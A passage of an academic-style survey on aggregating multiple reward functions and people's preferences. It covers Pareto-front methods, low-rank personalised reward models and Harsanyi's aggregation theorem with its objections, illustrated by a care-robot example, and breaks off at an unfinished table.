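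The measured improvements are large in some tasks. On a simulated four-legged robot with two reward functions, D³PO reached a hypervolume of 288,000, while the best of five other methods reached 117,000. Its average weighted return was 398, compared with 216 for the best of the other methods. On a building-control task with nine reward functions, its hypervolume was 22% higher than that of C-MORL, a method from 2025, but its average weighted return was less than 2% higher.

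D³PO also has a training term that makes behaviour change in proportion to the weights. The network for a simulated humanoid robot produced a spread of trade-offs with this term, but settled on a single one without it. The term would be counterproductive for the care robot, because the best routine jumps straight from B to A at equal weights.

These tests provide little evidence about unsupported policies. Finding one cannot raise a method's average weighted return, because at every choice of weights some other policy scores higher. It can raise hypervolume, but Ambadkar and colleagues classify four of the five rival methods as also optimising weighted sums. Nearly all the methods would therefore probably miss a compromise like C, and comparing their scores would not reveal the omission.

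Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, aim for the whole Pareto front. They replace the maximum in Chebyshev scoring with a smooth approximation:

−τ log[exp(w1(p1 − V1)/τ) + exp(w2(p2 − V2)/τ)].

As τ gets smaller, the smoothed rule gets closer to the ordinary one. With the ideal point at (10, 10) and equal weights, C scores −3.69 at τ = 1, while A and B each score −5.01. At τ = 10, C scores −9.93 and the other two each score −9.74, so too much smoothing ranks C below A and B, as the weighted sum does.

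For problems with finitely many states and actions and with randomised policies, Kubo and colleagues prove that each choice of positive weights has exactly one best value vector, that every point on the front is best for some weights, and that the best vector changes smoothly with the weights. They also give an algorithm that converges to this vector. Each round, the algorithm calculates how much a small gain on each aim would improve the smooth score, uses those amounts as temporary weights in an ordinary problem, and moves part of the way towards that problem's solution. Updating the temporary weights as the returns change avoids the broken recursion. In a test with four states and 100 choices of weights, weighted sums found only the corners of the front, while this algorithm also found solutions spread along the edges.

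The proofs rely on randomisation to make the front convex in these finite problems, so they don't cover deterministic policies like C. They also don't cover neural networks, which Kubo and colleagues tested on eight standard tasks with eight training runs each. Their method had an average rank of 1.75 for hypervolume, the best of six methods, compared with 4.25 for weighted sums. The two methods' ranks for average weighted return were much closer, at 3.12 and 3.88.

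One of the tasks was the concave version of Deep Sea Treasure, where weights cannot select the intermediate treasures. The new method reached a hypervolume of 8,310, compared with 2,010 for weighted sums. Much of the gap must come from how well the networks learned, rather than from the new method finding treasures that weights miss, because both methods had a lower average weighted return than a policy that weighted sums can select. A submarine that always fetched the treasure worth 124 in 19 steps would average (124 − 19)/2 = 52.5 over evenly spread weights, while the new method averaged 41.5 and weighted sums averaged 3.3.

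The default version of the task gives similar evidence. Its map is convex, so weights could in principle select the intermediate treasures, yet weighted sums reached a hypervolume of only 800. The new method reached 1,010, and C-MORL, which trains a set of separate policies, reached 1,990. Researchers would have to list the treasures a network reaches on the concave map, as Shah and Jeewa did for simpler agents, to find out whether it can offer an expert something like C.

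## Describing each expert by personal weights on shared reward functions

A designer who offers experts a convex coverage set assumes that each expert's preferences can be described by weights on the shared reward functions, such as 0.8 and 0.2 for the nurse and 0.3 and 0.7 for the therapist. This assumption does not hold for everyone. Even when it does, the designer usually has to infer the weights, and sometimes the shared reward functions too, from people's choices.

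### How many rankings the weights can produce

As the weight on safety falls from 1 to 0, the ranking of the robot's routines changes three times.

| Weight on safety | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| 1 to 0.6 | A, C, B |
| 0.6 to 0.5 | A, B, C |
| 0.5 to 0.4 | B, A, C |
| 0.4 to 0 | B, C, A |

There are six ways to rank three routines, but no weights produce the rankings C, A, B or C, B, A. Weights therefore can't describe an expert who likes C best unless the designer adds a non-linear reward, such as the smaller of the two returns.

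The same reasoning limits the number of rankings for longer lists of options. With two basis reward functions, the order of any two options flips at most once as the weight moves from one reward to the other. Four options make six pairs, so there are at most six flips, which allow seven of the 24 possible rankings. If weights may also be negative, the weight vector can turn through a full circle instead of a quarter circle. Each pair then flips twice, which gives 12 rankings if no two pairs flip at the same weights. For n options, the limits are n(n − 1)/2 + 1 rankings with non-negative weights and n(n − 1) with weights of any sign.

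More basis rewards allow more rankings. Thomas Cover's *The number of linearly inducible orderings of points in d-space* (1967), which *Permutations of point sets in ℝᵈ* (2021) cites, deals with the general case. Let Q(n, d) be the number of rankings of n options in general position, with d basis rewards and weights of any sign. Then

Q(n, d) = Q(n − 1, d) + (n − 1) × Q(n − 1, d − 1).

The last term counts the rankings that a new option adds. The new option can tie with any of the n − 1 old options, and the weights that produce each tie form a boundary with one fewer dimension. The old options have Q(n − 1, d − 1) different rankings along that boundary, and each adds one new ranking because the new option can come just above or just below the option it ties with.

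| Basis rewards | Rankings of 4 options | Rankings of 10 options |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | 90 |
| 3 | 24 (all) | 1,742 |
| 6 | 24 (all) | 557,640 |
| 9 | 24 (all) | 3,628,800 (all) |

With n − 1 basis rewards for n answers, any ranking can be produced by some choice of weights, so the claim that weights describe an expert rules out no ranking. A language model can give so many answers to a question that a short list of basis rewards excludes nearly all rankings of them. That may not matter, since probably nobody holds most of those rankings. Whether a short list is enough therefore depends on how real people's preferences vary.

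### Learning the list and the weights from choices

In the care robot example, the designer already had a list that included safety and independence. The reward-feature model of Barreto and colleagues learns its list from people's choices between a language model's answers.

1. Raters compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. The designer records each choice with an anonymous label for the rater.
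2. A neural network takes a prompt and an answer and produces d numbers, the shared reward features that each rater h combines using d personal weights.
3. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for choices between two items, converts rewards into probabilities. If h's rewards for two answers are r and r′, the probability that h chooses the first is 1/(1 + e^(−(r − r′))).
4. Training adjusts the network and all the raters' weights together, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.
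5. The designer then freezes the network. When a new person arrives, she collects a few choices from them and fits only their d weights.

For the widower's home, the formula predicts that the nurse, who scores A at 8 and C at 4, would choose A over C 98% of the time. The therapist, who scores them at 3 and 4, would choose A 27% of the time. If another expert chose C over both A and B, the best-fitting non-negative weights that add up to 1 would be 0.5 and 0.5. With these weights, C scores lowest, so the model would predict that she'd choose C over A only 27% of the time.

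Fitting a new person's weights is a logistic regression, a convex problem that standard methods solve reliably. Training the network is harder, but Barreto and colleagues accept this because a developer can do it once, with plenty of data and computing power.

They also prove a bound on how far a model's average error on the training data can be from its error on the whole population. With m raters and n comparisons from each, the main term of the bound is proportional to √((W/n + B)/m), where W measures how much the error varies within one rater's comparisons and B measures how much the average error varies between raters. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters reduces only the W term, while adding raters reduces both. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each comes from a newly sampled rater.

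### Tests with simulated raters

Barreto and colleagues tested the model on simulated raters. They defined 13 properties of an answer, such as its length and its number of adverbs. Each rater either liked or disliked each property, so there are 8,192 possible raters. The network started as a small language model and had to find useful features without seeing the 13 properties. The researchers measured how well it predicted the choices of 500 simulated raters who were not included in training.

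| Choices collected from the new user | Correct predictions, with 32 learned features |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

A single reward function for everyone was right 62.6% of the time. Personal weights were less accurate than this when the model had only five choices to learn from, and more accurate when it had ten.

Another comparison shows why the features must be learned from data that identifies the raters. The researchers fitted personal weights to the 1,024 internal features of the network behind the single reward function, using ten choices per user. Accuracy was 62.9%, about the same as without personal weights. The network had been trained to predict the average choice, and its features apparently lacked the information needed to distinguish between users.

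Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two language models from 2024, did no better than chance when Barreto and colleagues put ten of a user's choices in the prompt. They suspect the models ignored those choices and relied on their own judgement. Newer models may do better.

In a further test, the researchers used published reward models in place of raters, eight on one dataset and ten on another. They trained on all but one of these models and treated the remaining one as the new user. The reward-feature model matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. The published models were trained on human choices, but each reflects the average opinion of a group, and the researchers kept only the examples on which at least three of them disagreed with the majority. The test therefore provides little evidence about how much individual people differ.

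### Other low-rank reward models

Several groups published similar models at about the same time. These models are usually called low-rank, a term that describes a table with one row for each person and one column for each answer. If every row is a weighted sum of d basis rows, the table has rank at most d. In the robot's table, the nurse's row is (8, 2, 4) and the therapist's is (3, 7, 4), and C's score in any row is 0.4 times the sum of the other two. A designer who knows how an expert scores A and B can therefore fill in C. Larger tables allow a greater reduction in the number of values needed. For 1,000 people and 10,000 answers, a full table has 10 million entries, but five basis rewards and everyone's weights take 55,000 numbers.

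*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for asking each new person as few questions as possible. The method asks the person to compare the two answers for which its prediction of her choice is least certain. Suppose an expert has just chosen A over B, so her weight on safety is probably above 0.5. Asking her about A and C would reveal little, because everyone with a weight above 0.4 prefers A. Asking about B and C would show whether her weight is above 0.6. In the paper's tests, 15 questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 chosen at random.

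The paper also includes a small study in which 28 volunteers each compared 30 pairs of answers. The first 15 choices determined the volunteer's weights. In each of the other 15 pairs, one answer came from GPT-4o and the other was a version of that answer adapted to those weights. The volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). However, the basis rewards came from simulated raters. The study also didn't test whether volunteers would have liked answers adapted to somebody else's weights just as much, so some of the gain may have come from changes that nearly everyone likes.

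In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) require each person's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. They tested this on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated language-model conversations. LoRe correctly predicted 71.0% of choices by people not included in training, using fewer than four examples from each, compared with 61.0% for a single reward function. It also did better than a single reward function at predicting how 40 paid workers compared summaries of Reddit posts.

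The PRISM result now looks doubtful. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found that LoRe's published code stored each chosen answer as plain text but each rejected answer as a list, with brackets and quotation marks around it. A model could therefore identify the rejected answer by its punctuation. When they fixed this, the accuracy they measured fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model that LoRe starts from. Citing private correspondence with Bose and colleagues, they say this bug explains the higher published figures. They did not retest the Reddit data.

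Two other papers describe each person differently. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticizes the earlier methods for estimating each person's weights in isolation and giving no measure of uncertainty. An expert who has only chosen A over B might have any weight on safety above 0.5, and a single estimate does not show that range. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) gives each person their own reward model but requires the adjustments to its parameters to come from a shared low-rank structure. If the network is non-linear, the resulting rewards need not be weighted sums of any short list of reward functions.

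### Separating what people share from how they differ

A model with personal weights can beat a pretrained reward model even if the personal part contributes nothing, because it may have learned more about what everyone likes. Eldagla and colleagues designed Reward Basis Decomposition to separate this shared improvement from the effect of personalization. In this method, a person's weights are the sum of a population part, which is the same for everybody, and a personal deviation. For the nurse and the therapist, the population part could be their average, 0.55 on safety and 0.45 on independence. The nurse's deviation would then be +0.25 and −0.25, and the therapist's −0.25 and +0.25.

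Person u's reward for an answer is e · V(w̄ + δ_u), where e is a list of 4,096 numbers that a pretrained reward model produces for the prompt and answer, V converts e into basis rewards, w̄ holds the population weights, and δ_u is person u's deviation from those weights. Training fits V, w̄ and all the deviations together, with a penalty on large values. Setting every deviation to zero after training shows how much accuracy depends on the deviations.

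The weights may be negative, which matters when people want opposite things. In a test with simulated raters, the method was right 89.0% of the time with one basis reward. LoRe was right 50.9% of the time with one basis reward, because its non-negative weights give everyone the same ranking. With two basis rewards, LoRe reached 88.8%, since the second could be the reverse of the first.

Personal deviations from the population weights did not measurably improve predictions of real raters' choices. Eldagla and colleagues studied 200 people, with a median of 225 comparisons each, from Community Alignment, a dataset of 15,000 participants in five countries. The pretrained reward model was right 64.0% of the time, and the new method was three percentage points more accurate. Removing the deviations changed the new method's accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. The result held among people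 with at least 200 comparisons, and also without the penalty on deviations. For 60 new people, fitting a deviation to five comparisons made predictions 1.2 points less accurate than using the population weights alone, and fitting it to more comparisons did no better than those weights. On PRISM, a person's own fitted weights predicted their choices about as well as another person's did.

The researchers also checked that the method could find personal differences when they existed. They simulated 60 raters who often wanted opposite things, and personal weights were right 91% of the time, compared with 52% for one shared set. They then added an artificial disagreement between two groups to the PRISM data, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so PRISM has enough comparisons per person to reveal a strong difference of that kind. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that real differences might be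 weaker or take a form the method can't detect.

The second possibility deserves more attention, because both checks placed the disagreement directly in the 4,096 numbers that describe each answer. Neither could show whether those numbers capture what real people disagree about. They come from a reward model that doesn't distinguish between people, and Barreto and colleagues found that features learned this way were of little use for personal weights. Training the whole network on the same data with the raters identified would be a fairer test.

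### How many basis rewards people need

We don't yet have a reliable estimate of how many basis rewards are needed to describe real raters. Shenfeld and colleagues found little improvement beyond six on PRISM, with 40 choices per person. But their method needs different people to judge the same pair of answers, which rarely happens in PRISM, so they had language models imitate the participants. The result may therefore reflect how language models imitate different people rather than how those people differ. Bose and colleagues used the data to select a number of basis rewards between 2 and 50.

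In Barreto and colleagues' simulations, raters differed on exactly 13 properties, but predictions were most reliable across different populations when the network learned at least 32 features. The extra features may compensate for the network learning the properties imperfectly. With too many features, however, the model can treat each training rater as a separate case and learn nothing that applies to new raters.

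The number of named criteria is also a poor guide to how many are independent. Eldagla and colleagues represented 11 concepts, such as safety, fluency and confidence, as directions in their reward model's 4,096-dimensional space. By a standard measure of overlap, the 11 concepts amounted to only about 3.5 independent ones. The directions for safety and values were almost identical.

### Why the weights are not unique

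Even when a model predicts everyone's choices perfectly, its weights may not mean what they seem to. A designer could replace safety and independence with two other basis rewards, their sum and safety minus independence, and represent the same preferences with different weights.

| | Weights on safety and independence | Weights on the sum and the difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nurse | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.5 and 0.3 |
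| Therapist | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.5 and −0.2 |

The nurse still scores A, B and C at 8, 2 and 4, and the therapist's scores don't change either, so we can't tell from their choices which list is right. Shenfeld and colleagues note that the same is true of any invertible matrix R, because multiplying the basis rewards by R and the weights by its inverse leaves every reward unchanged. Researchers often call this rotating the basis, although R may also stretch or skew it.

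A large weight on the first learned feature therefore can't be read as concern for safety, and the weights alone don't show that the nurse and the therapist agree about something. Eldagla and colleagues report only quantities that a change of basis can't affect, such as the population's reward function and each person's complete reward function. Barreto and colleagues suggest adding by hand some features whose meaning is known in advance, such as a measure of safety.

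Naming learned features afterwards is less dependable. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 label each feature by looking at the answers that scored highest and lowest on it, and recovered several of the traits they had built into their simulated raters. But when Eldagla and colleagues had two language models write examples of the same concepts from identical prompts, the resulting directions sometimes differed greatly. For repetition, the angle between them was about 104 degrees.

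Requiring non-negative weights reduces the number of possible bases but can make it impossible to represent some new people accurately. If all the training raters' weights on safety lie between 0.3 and 0.8, the therapist's and the nurse's reward functions could serve as the basis, and everyone in the group would have non-negative weights on them. A new expert who cares only about safety would then need a weight of 1.4 on the nurse's reward and −0.4 on the therapist's. LoRe doesn't allow negative weights, so it would have to give her the same reward function as the nurse.

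### Criteria missing from the list

The gap is larger when a new person cares about something that no training rater did. Suppose the robot can do routine C with or without a camera. If nobody in the training group minded cameras, their ratings gave the network no training signal to distinguish the two versions, and both have the same feature values. Their rewards are equal for every choice of weights, so the model predicts that the widower will choose each version half the time. More answers from the widower won't help, because the designer froze the features.

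The tests on simulated users don't cover this case. The 500 new users in Barreto and colleagues' tests combined likes and dislikes in new ways, but the 13 properties were the same as in training. In one experiment, the training raters came from a population with different tastes from the new users, and accuracy fell, though much less than for a single reward function.

The same thing can happen even when a few training raters care about the missing criterion. If 98 raters judge only by safety and independence, two also care about cameras, and the designer allows only two basis rewards, the best fit will probably ignore cameras. The method of averaging affects who counts as a minority. LoRe gives every training rater equal influence on the basis, while Reward Basis Decomposition gives every comparison equal influence, so people who answer more questions have more influence on which features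 the model learns.

A missing criterion can also distort the weights on the others. Suppose routine A needs a camera and routine B doesn't. The widower would like the robot to do everything for him, but he can't stand being filmed, so he chooses B over A every time. If the model includes only safety and independence, it gives him a large weight on independence, and the robot leaves him to do things for himself.

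## Combining all experts into one weighted sum

In a house where the nurse and the therapist are both in charge, the robot needs one ranking that combines their preferences, even if personal weights describe each of them perfectly. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave the best-known argument that this group ranking must be a weighted sum.

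Suppose again that the nurse cares only about safety and the therapist only about independence. A scores 10 on safety and 0 on independence, so its reward is 10 for the nurse and 0 for the therapist.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem concerns lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes. The fair coin flip between A and B is a lottery, and so is getting A with probability 1. Mongin (1994) states the theorem with these premises.

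1. Each expert maximises expected utility. She has a number for every outcome and prefers the lottery with the higher average.
2. The group also maximises expected utility, with a utility function of its own.
3. If every expert is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. Economists call this condition Pareto indifference.

It follows that the group's value for any lottery p is

V(p) = c + w1·V1(p) + ... + wk·Vk(p),

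where V1, ..., Vk are the experts' expected utilities, c is a constant, and the weights are the same for every lottery. None of the premises mentions addition, and the group's utility function could have been anything to begin with. They do exclude majority voting, which can rank options in a circle.

The proof has three steps.

1. List every expert's value for a lottery. If two lotteries have the same list, every expert is indifferent between them, so the group is too. The group's value therefore depends only on the list.
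2. Mix two lotteries in any proportion. Because the experts maximise expected utility, the list for the mixture is the average of the two lists in that proportion. Because the group does so as well, its value for the mixture is the same average of its two values.
3. A function that turns averages of lists into averages of values has no curves in it. It must be a weighted sum plus a constant.

In the robot's case, the lists fill the triangle between A, B and C. Once the group has chosen values for the three corners, averaging determines its value for every other point, so the group's values form a flat sheet over the triangle.

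Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) explain the result with fruit in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. In one lottery, a coin decides whether both get the fruit they like or both get coconuts. In another, the coin decides which of them gets the fruit they like and which gets a coconut. Each person has the same chances in both lotteries, so the group must be indifferent between them. If two coconuts count as zero, the value of pleasing both people must therefore equal the value of pleasing only Ann plus the value of pleasing only Bob, with no extra credit for pleasing them together.

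This version assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur alongside any outcome for Bob. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that Harsanyi's own proof relied on a similar assumption without stating it, and that Resnik pointed this out in 1983. Other mathematicians have since proved the theorem without the assumption, but the weights may not be unique in that case. For example, if A and B were the robot's only routines, the two experts' values would always add up to 10. The preferences of a group that always sided with the nurse could then be represented by a weight of 1 for the nurse and 0 for the therapist, or by 0 for the nurse and −1 for the therapist.

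### What makes the weights positive

Pareto indifference allows negative weights even when the experts' values vary freely. For example, a group that values every lottery at V1 − V2 is indifferent whenever both experts are, but it gives the therapist's values, V2, a negative weight. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, deliberately keeps this weaker premise. He reasons that if everyone except a sociopath is indifferent between two options, the group may prefer the one the sociopath likes less.

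Positive weights require a stronger premise called strong Pareto. If every expert finds one lottery at least as good as another, the group must too, and if at least one expert also strictly prefers it, so must the group. Epstein and Segal (1992) note in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* that all the weights can then be positive.

The stronger premise matters most when experts disagree widely. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) points out that if individual preferences are diverse enough, some linear combination of them reproduces any expected-utility preference. Even two experts are diverse enough for the robot's three routines. For example, a group might rank C first and be indifferent between A and B. Weights of −0.5 on each expert and a constant of 5 represent this preference, with scores of 0 for A and B and 1 for C. This sum satisfies all three of Harsanyi's premises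 but violates strong Pareto, because it scores C above the fair coin (1 against 0), although each expert prefers the coin (5) to C (4).

Under strong Pareto, the group can't rank C first. Both experts prefer the coin to C, so the group must too. But the group's value for the coin is the average of its values for A and B, so at least one of those routines must rank above C.

A family that has ruled out coin tosses may ask why a lottery it will never permit should affect its choice between routines. A defender of the theorem can answer that real routines are also lotteries, since nobody knows how often the widower will fall with any of them. The family therefore needs a way to rank lotteries, and it would have to explain why that method stops working when the chances come from a coin.

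*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that if a group only nearly satisfies the Pareto conditions, its utility function is still close to a weighted sum. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) covers experts who decline to compare some options. For finite groups, expected total utility still represents the group's ranking, but each utility may have to be richer than a single number.

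### Utilities and points

The theorem applies to sums of the experts' utilities, so it may not justify adding their reward points. An expert's utility function includes her attitude to risk. If the nurse would rather have 5 points of safety for certain than an even chance of 10 or 0, her utility isn't proportional to her points.

Suppose that each expert's utility for an outcome is the square root of her points.

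| Option | Sum of points | Sum of expected utilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 3.16 |
| B | 10 | 3.16 |
| C | 8 | 4 |
| The fair coin | 10 | 3.16 |

C now wins with equal weights, although no non-negative weights on the points could select it. Preferring C to the coin no longer violates strong Pareto, because each expert gets a utility of 2 from C and an expected utility of 1.58 from the coin. A weighted sum can therefore represent a group that wants a compromise, as long as the experts dislike taking risks with their own aims.

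Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use the same curve to explain an objection by the economist Amartya Sen. Giving two people 5 units of well-being each produces the same total as giving one person 10 and the other nothing, but a higher sum of square roots. Harsanyi's theorem therefore doesn't show that a group should maximise total well-being unless utility is proportional to well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk still think the theorem is important because it connects attitudes to risk with attitudes to inequality. If everyone has good reason to avoid gambling with well-being, the group has the same reason to avoid distributing it unequally.

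The first premise fails for an expert who applies a worst-case rule to averages, but not for one who applies it to each widower's life separately. Epstein and Segal mention experiments that cast doubt on whether people generally maximise expected utility. They also note that it matters when people learn the outcome. A young man waiting for a military draft lottery has to plan his life before he knows the result, so the uncertainty harms him in a way that isn't reflected in the probabilities of the final outcomes. The premise is easier to defend as a standard for careful judgement than as a description of how experts choose.

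### Diamond's objection and the fair coin

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, Diamond (1967) attacked the premise that the group maximises expected utility. In his example, a government has one indivisible good and two people with equal claims to it. It can give the good to the first person or toss a coin to decide who gets it. If the government is indifferent to which person gets the good, the independence axiom requires it to be indifferent between tossing the coin and choosing the first person. Many people would prefer the coin because it gives both claimants a chance.

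The same is true of the nurse and the therapist if the nurse's reward is safety and the therapist's is independence. When both rewards have a weight of 1, A, B and the fair coin all score 10. When the weights are unequal, either A or B scores higher than the coin. No weighted sum can therefore rank the coin above both A and B.

Epstein and Segal report that Harsanyi replied in 1975 by asking why an official lottery should be fairer than the one that has already taken place through the accidents of birth and life history. If tossing coins had moral value, he argued, a government should want to use genetic engineering to redistribute people's genes at random, which hardly anyone would consider an improvement.

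A related reply is that a group that prefers a coin toss could never stop tossing. Suppose the group scores options by multiplying the experts' average returns. A and B score 0, C scores 16, and the coin toss scores 25. The robot tosses the coin and it lands on A. If the group then applies the same rule to the choice between taking A and tossing again, A scores 0 and another toss scores 25, so the robot keeps tossing forever.

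Epstein and Segal answer that the group should take the first toss into account. The therapist had her chance and lost, so the two experts no longer have equal claims. Suppose that, after the coin lands on A, the group scores each option as if the 50% chance of B that it had before the toss still counted.

| Option after the coin lands on A | Average returns, including the lost chance of B | Product |
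| --- | --- | --- |
| Carry out A | (5, 5) | 25 |
| Toss again | (2.5, 7.5) | 18.75 |
| Switch to C | (2, 7) | 14 |

The group carries out A, as it planned. Epstein and Segal treat the genetic example the same way. Chance has already determined everyone's genes, and redrawing them would make things worse. A weighted sum, by contrast, is indifferent between leaving the genes alone and redrawing them, which is also hard to accept.

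They also prove that such a group's value must be a quadratic function of the experts' utilities if its preferences satisfy strong Pareto, continuity and two conditions that replace independence. The function could be the product above, or one that rises with the average of the experts' utilities and falls with their variance. Both conditions apply when the group is indifferent between two lotteries. The first is weaker than independence and requires a mixture of one-third of the first lottery and two-thirds of the second to be as good as the reverse mixture. The second contradicts independence by requiring an equal mixture to be better than either lottery if the experts disagree about them, whereas independence would make it exactly as good.

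Another way to favour equality is to score each outcome by the utility of the less satisfied expert, then average those scores, weighted by each outcome's probability. The group still maximises expected utility under this rule, but it can rank one option above another that both experts prefer.

| Rule | A | B | C | Fair coin | Premise it breaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | 10 | 10 | 8 | 10 | none |
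| Product of average returns | 0 | 0 | 16 | 25 | independence for the group |
| Average of the lower return in each outcome | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | strong Pareto |

The last rule selects C over the coin, although both experts would rather have the coin. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about what goals to give a powerful AI, concludes that when an intuition in favour of equality conflicts with Harsanyi's axioms, the intuition should go. (CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to base an AI's goals on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly.)

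The strength of Diamond's objection depends on what the experts' rewards represent. Two patients who need the same kidney each have a claim to it, and a fair chance of getting it matters to both. The nurse and the therapist are giving opinions about someone else's life, so a fair chance of having their advice followed matters much less. If they do care about having had that chance, a defender of the sum can include it in their utilities. Getting A after a fair toss and getting A without one are then different outcomes with different scores.

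### Comparing the experts' scales

A group sum depends on the scale each expert uses. The original nurse scores A, B and C at 8, 2 and 4, and the original therapist scores them at 3, 7 and 4, so A wins with equal weights. If the therapist multiplies her scores by 10, the totals become 38, 72 and 44, and B wins. To restore the original totals, the designer must cut the therapist's weight to a tenth.

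The theorem is consistent with both results because it shows only that some weights exist. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations* points out that the weights can be absorbed into the utility functions, which turns any weighted sum into an unweighted one. "Equal weights" therefore means nothing until someone fixes the units of each person's utility. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) criticises the usual practice in applied economics of averaging people's utilities across the population. Harsanyi's theorem permits that average, but it cannot justify the equal weights unless the scale of each person's utility has a meaning of its own.

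We can't learn the scale by observing the experts' choices. A therapist who scores the options 3, 7 and 4 makes the same choice between any two lotteries as one who scores them 30, 70 and 40. The Bradley-Terry model gives each person a scale when choices are noisy, but that scale measures how consistently she chooses. Someone who picks B over A every time may be decisive without caring much about the difference.

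A designer could instead set each expert's worst routine at 0 and her best at 1. With the original nurse and therapist, A and B then total 1 each, while C totals 0.58. But suppose the robot could also leave the widower to himself with the cellar door open, a routine worth −10 for safety and 10 for independence. Nobody would choose it over B, which is just as good for independence and much safer. Yet the nurse would score it at −6, so it would become the new 0 on her scale, and the gap between her scores for A and B would shrink from 1 to 0.43. B's total would rise to 1.57 while A's stayed at 1, so adding a routine that nobody wants would break the tie in favour of B, which the therapist prefers.

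Philosophers disagree about whether the theorem requires comparing different people's utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that John Broome thought it assumed such comparisons, while Richard Jeffrey thought they could be derived from it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Jacob Nebel, who argued in 2022 that the theorem neither assumes nor implies them. Harsanyi held that anyone who accepts the premises must act as if she compared people's utilities, much as a rational gambler must act as if she assigned probabilities to events even when she has little evidence.

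If well-being can be compared between people, an impartiality principle can fix the units of their utility functions. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add the principle that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Everyone then has the same utility function, apart from constants that do not affect the ranking. It is less clear how to apply this principle to experts. The designer would have to know when a gain by the nurse's standards is as large as a gain by the therapist's. The widower's well-being does not provide that comparison, because it is the same whichever of them is judging it.

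### Experts who disagree about the facts

The theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. A coin satisfies this easily, but experts often disagree about what will happen.

Suppose the robot will see a medical test result before it starts work. The single-minded nurse is 90% sure that the test will be positive, and the single-minded therapist is 90% sure that it will be negative. Under a proposed plan, the robot will do everything for the widower if the result is positive and leave him to himself if it is negative. Each expert expects to get 9 from this plan, so both prefer it to routine D, in which the robot watches the stairs and the stove, and which is worth 6 to each of them.

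But the experts' utilities add up to 10 under the plan, whatever the test result, and to 12 under D. A group that maximises the expected value of their equally weighted sum must therefore prefer D, whatever probability it assigns to a positive test. This means it cannot also follow the experts' unanimous preference for the plan.

Changing the weights does not solve the general problem. Suppose a bet gives the nurse one extra point if the test is positive, takes two points from her if it is negative, and makes no difference to the therapist. The nurse expects to gain 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points, so she wants the bet. Strong Pareto requires the group to want it too, so the group must think a positive test more than two thirds likely. A similar bet that gives the therapist a point if the test is negative means that the group must also think a positive test less than one third likely. The group cannot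 believe both, whatever positive weights it gives the two experts.

Philippe Mongin proved a general impossibility result of this kind in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995). According to Mongin and Pivato (2018), this leaves a group two approaches. It can respect unanimity before the uncertainty is resolved, or it can respect unanimity about final outcomes and apply a theory of rational choice to them. The two are compatible when everyone shares the same probabilities, but otherwise the group generally has to give one up.

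Mongin (2016) argues that some unanimous preferences don't deserve respect because people agree on a choice for different reasons, which he calls "spurious unanimity". The nurse and the therapist support the plan only because each expects to win, and one of them must be wrong about the test. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler take a similar view in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004), which requires the group to follow a unanimous preference only when the experts agree on the probabilities of the relevant events. The group's utility is then a weighted sum of the experts' utilities, and its probabilities are a weighted average of their probabilities. Such a group could choose D if it thought a positive test 50% likely.

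Averaging probabilities in this way, known as linear pooling, also appears in research on experts who give a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) describes a result for such experts: every probability the group considers must be a pooled average of probabilities that the experts consider.

Pitis suggests that the robot apply its own probabilities to everyone's utilities. The group then satisfies Harsanyi's premises for the preferences the experts would have if they shared the robot's beliefs, but not for their current preferences. This is attractive if the robot has seen the test result and the experts haven't. It is harder to justify if the experts know more than the robot, or if they dispute how it reached its estimate.

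A designer who still wants to respect the experts' preferences as they stand can add up the value each expert expects under her own beliefs. The plan then scores 18 and D scores 12. But that total is not the expected value of any single reward function, so the robot can't maximise it by standard methods. Grand-Clément found this for experts who disagree about what actions do.

### Experts with different discount factors

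Experts who share every belief may still differ in how much they care about the future. Pitis shows that this difference also prevents the group from having a single reward function with fixed weights. His example is a household robot that serves a married couple, Alice and Bob, who can't be assumed to be equally patient.

His main example is a person with two objectives, work and play, who spends each day on one or the other. A day of play earns 0.5 on the play objective, which has a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work earns 0.3 on the work objective, which has a discount factor of 0.9. She values a plan by adding its discounted totals for play and work.

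| Plan | Value on the first day |
| --- | --- |
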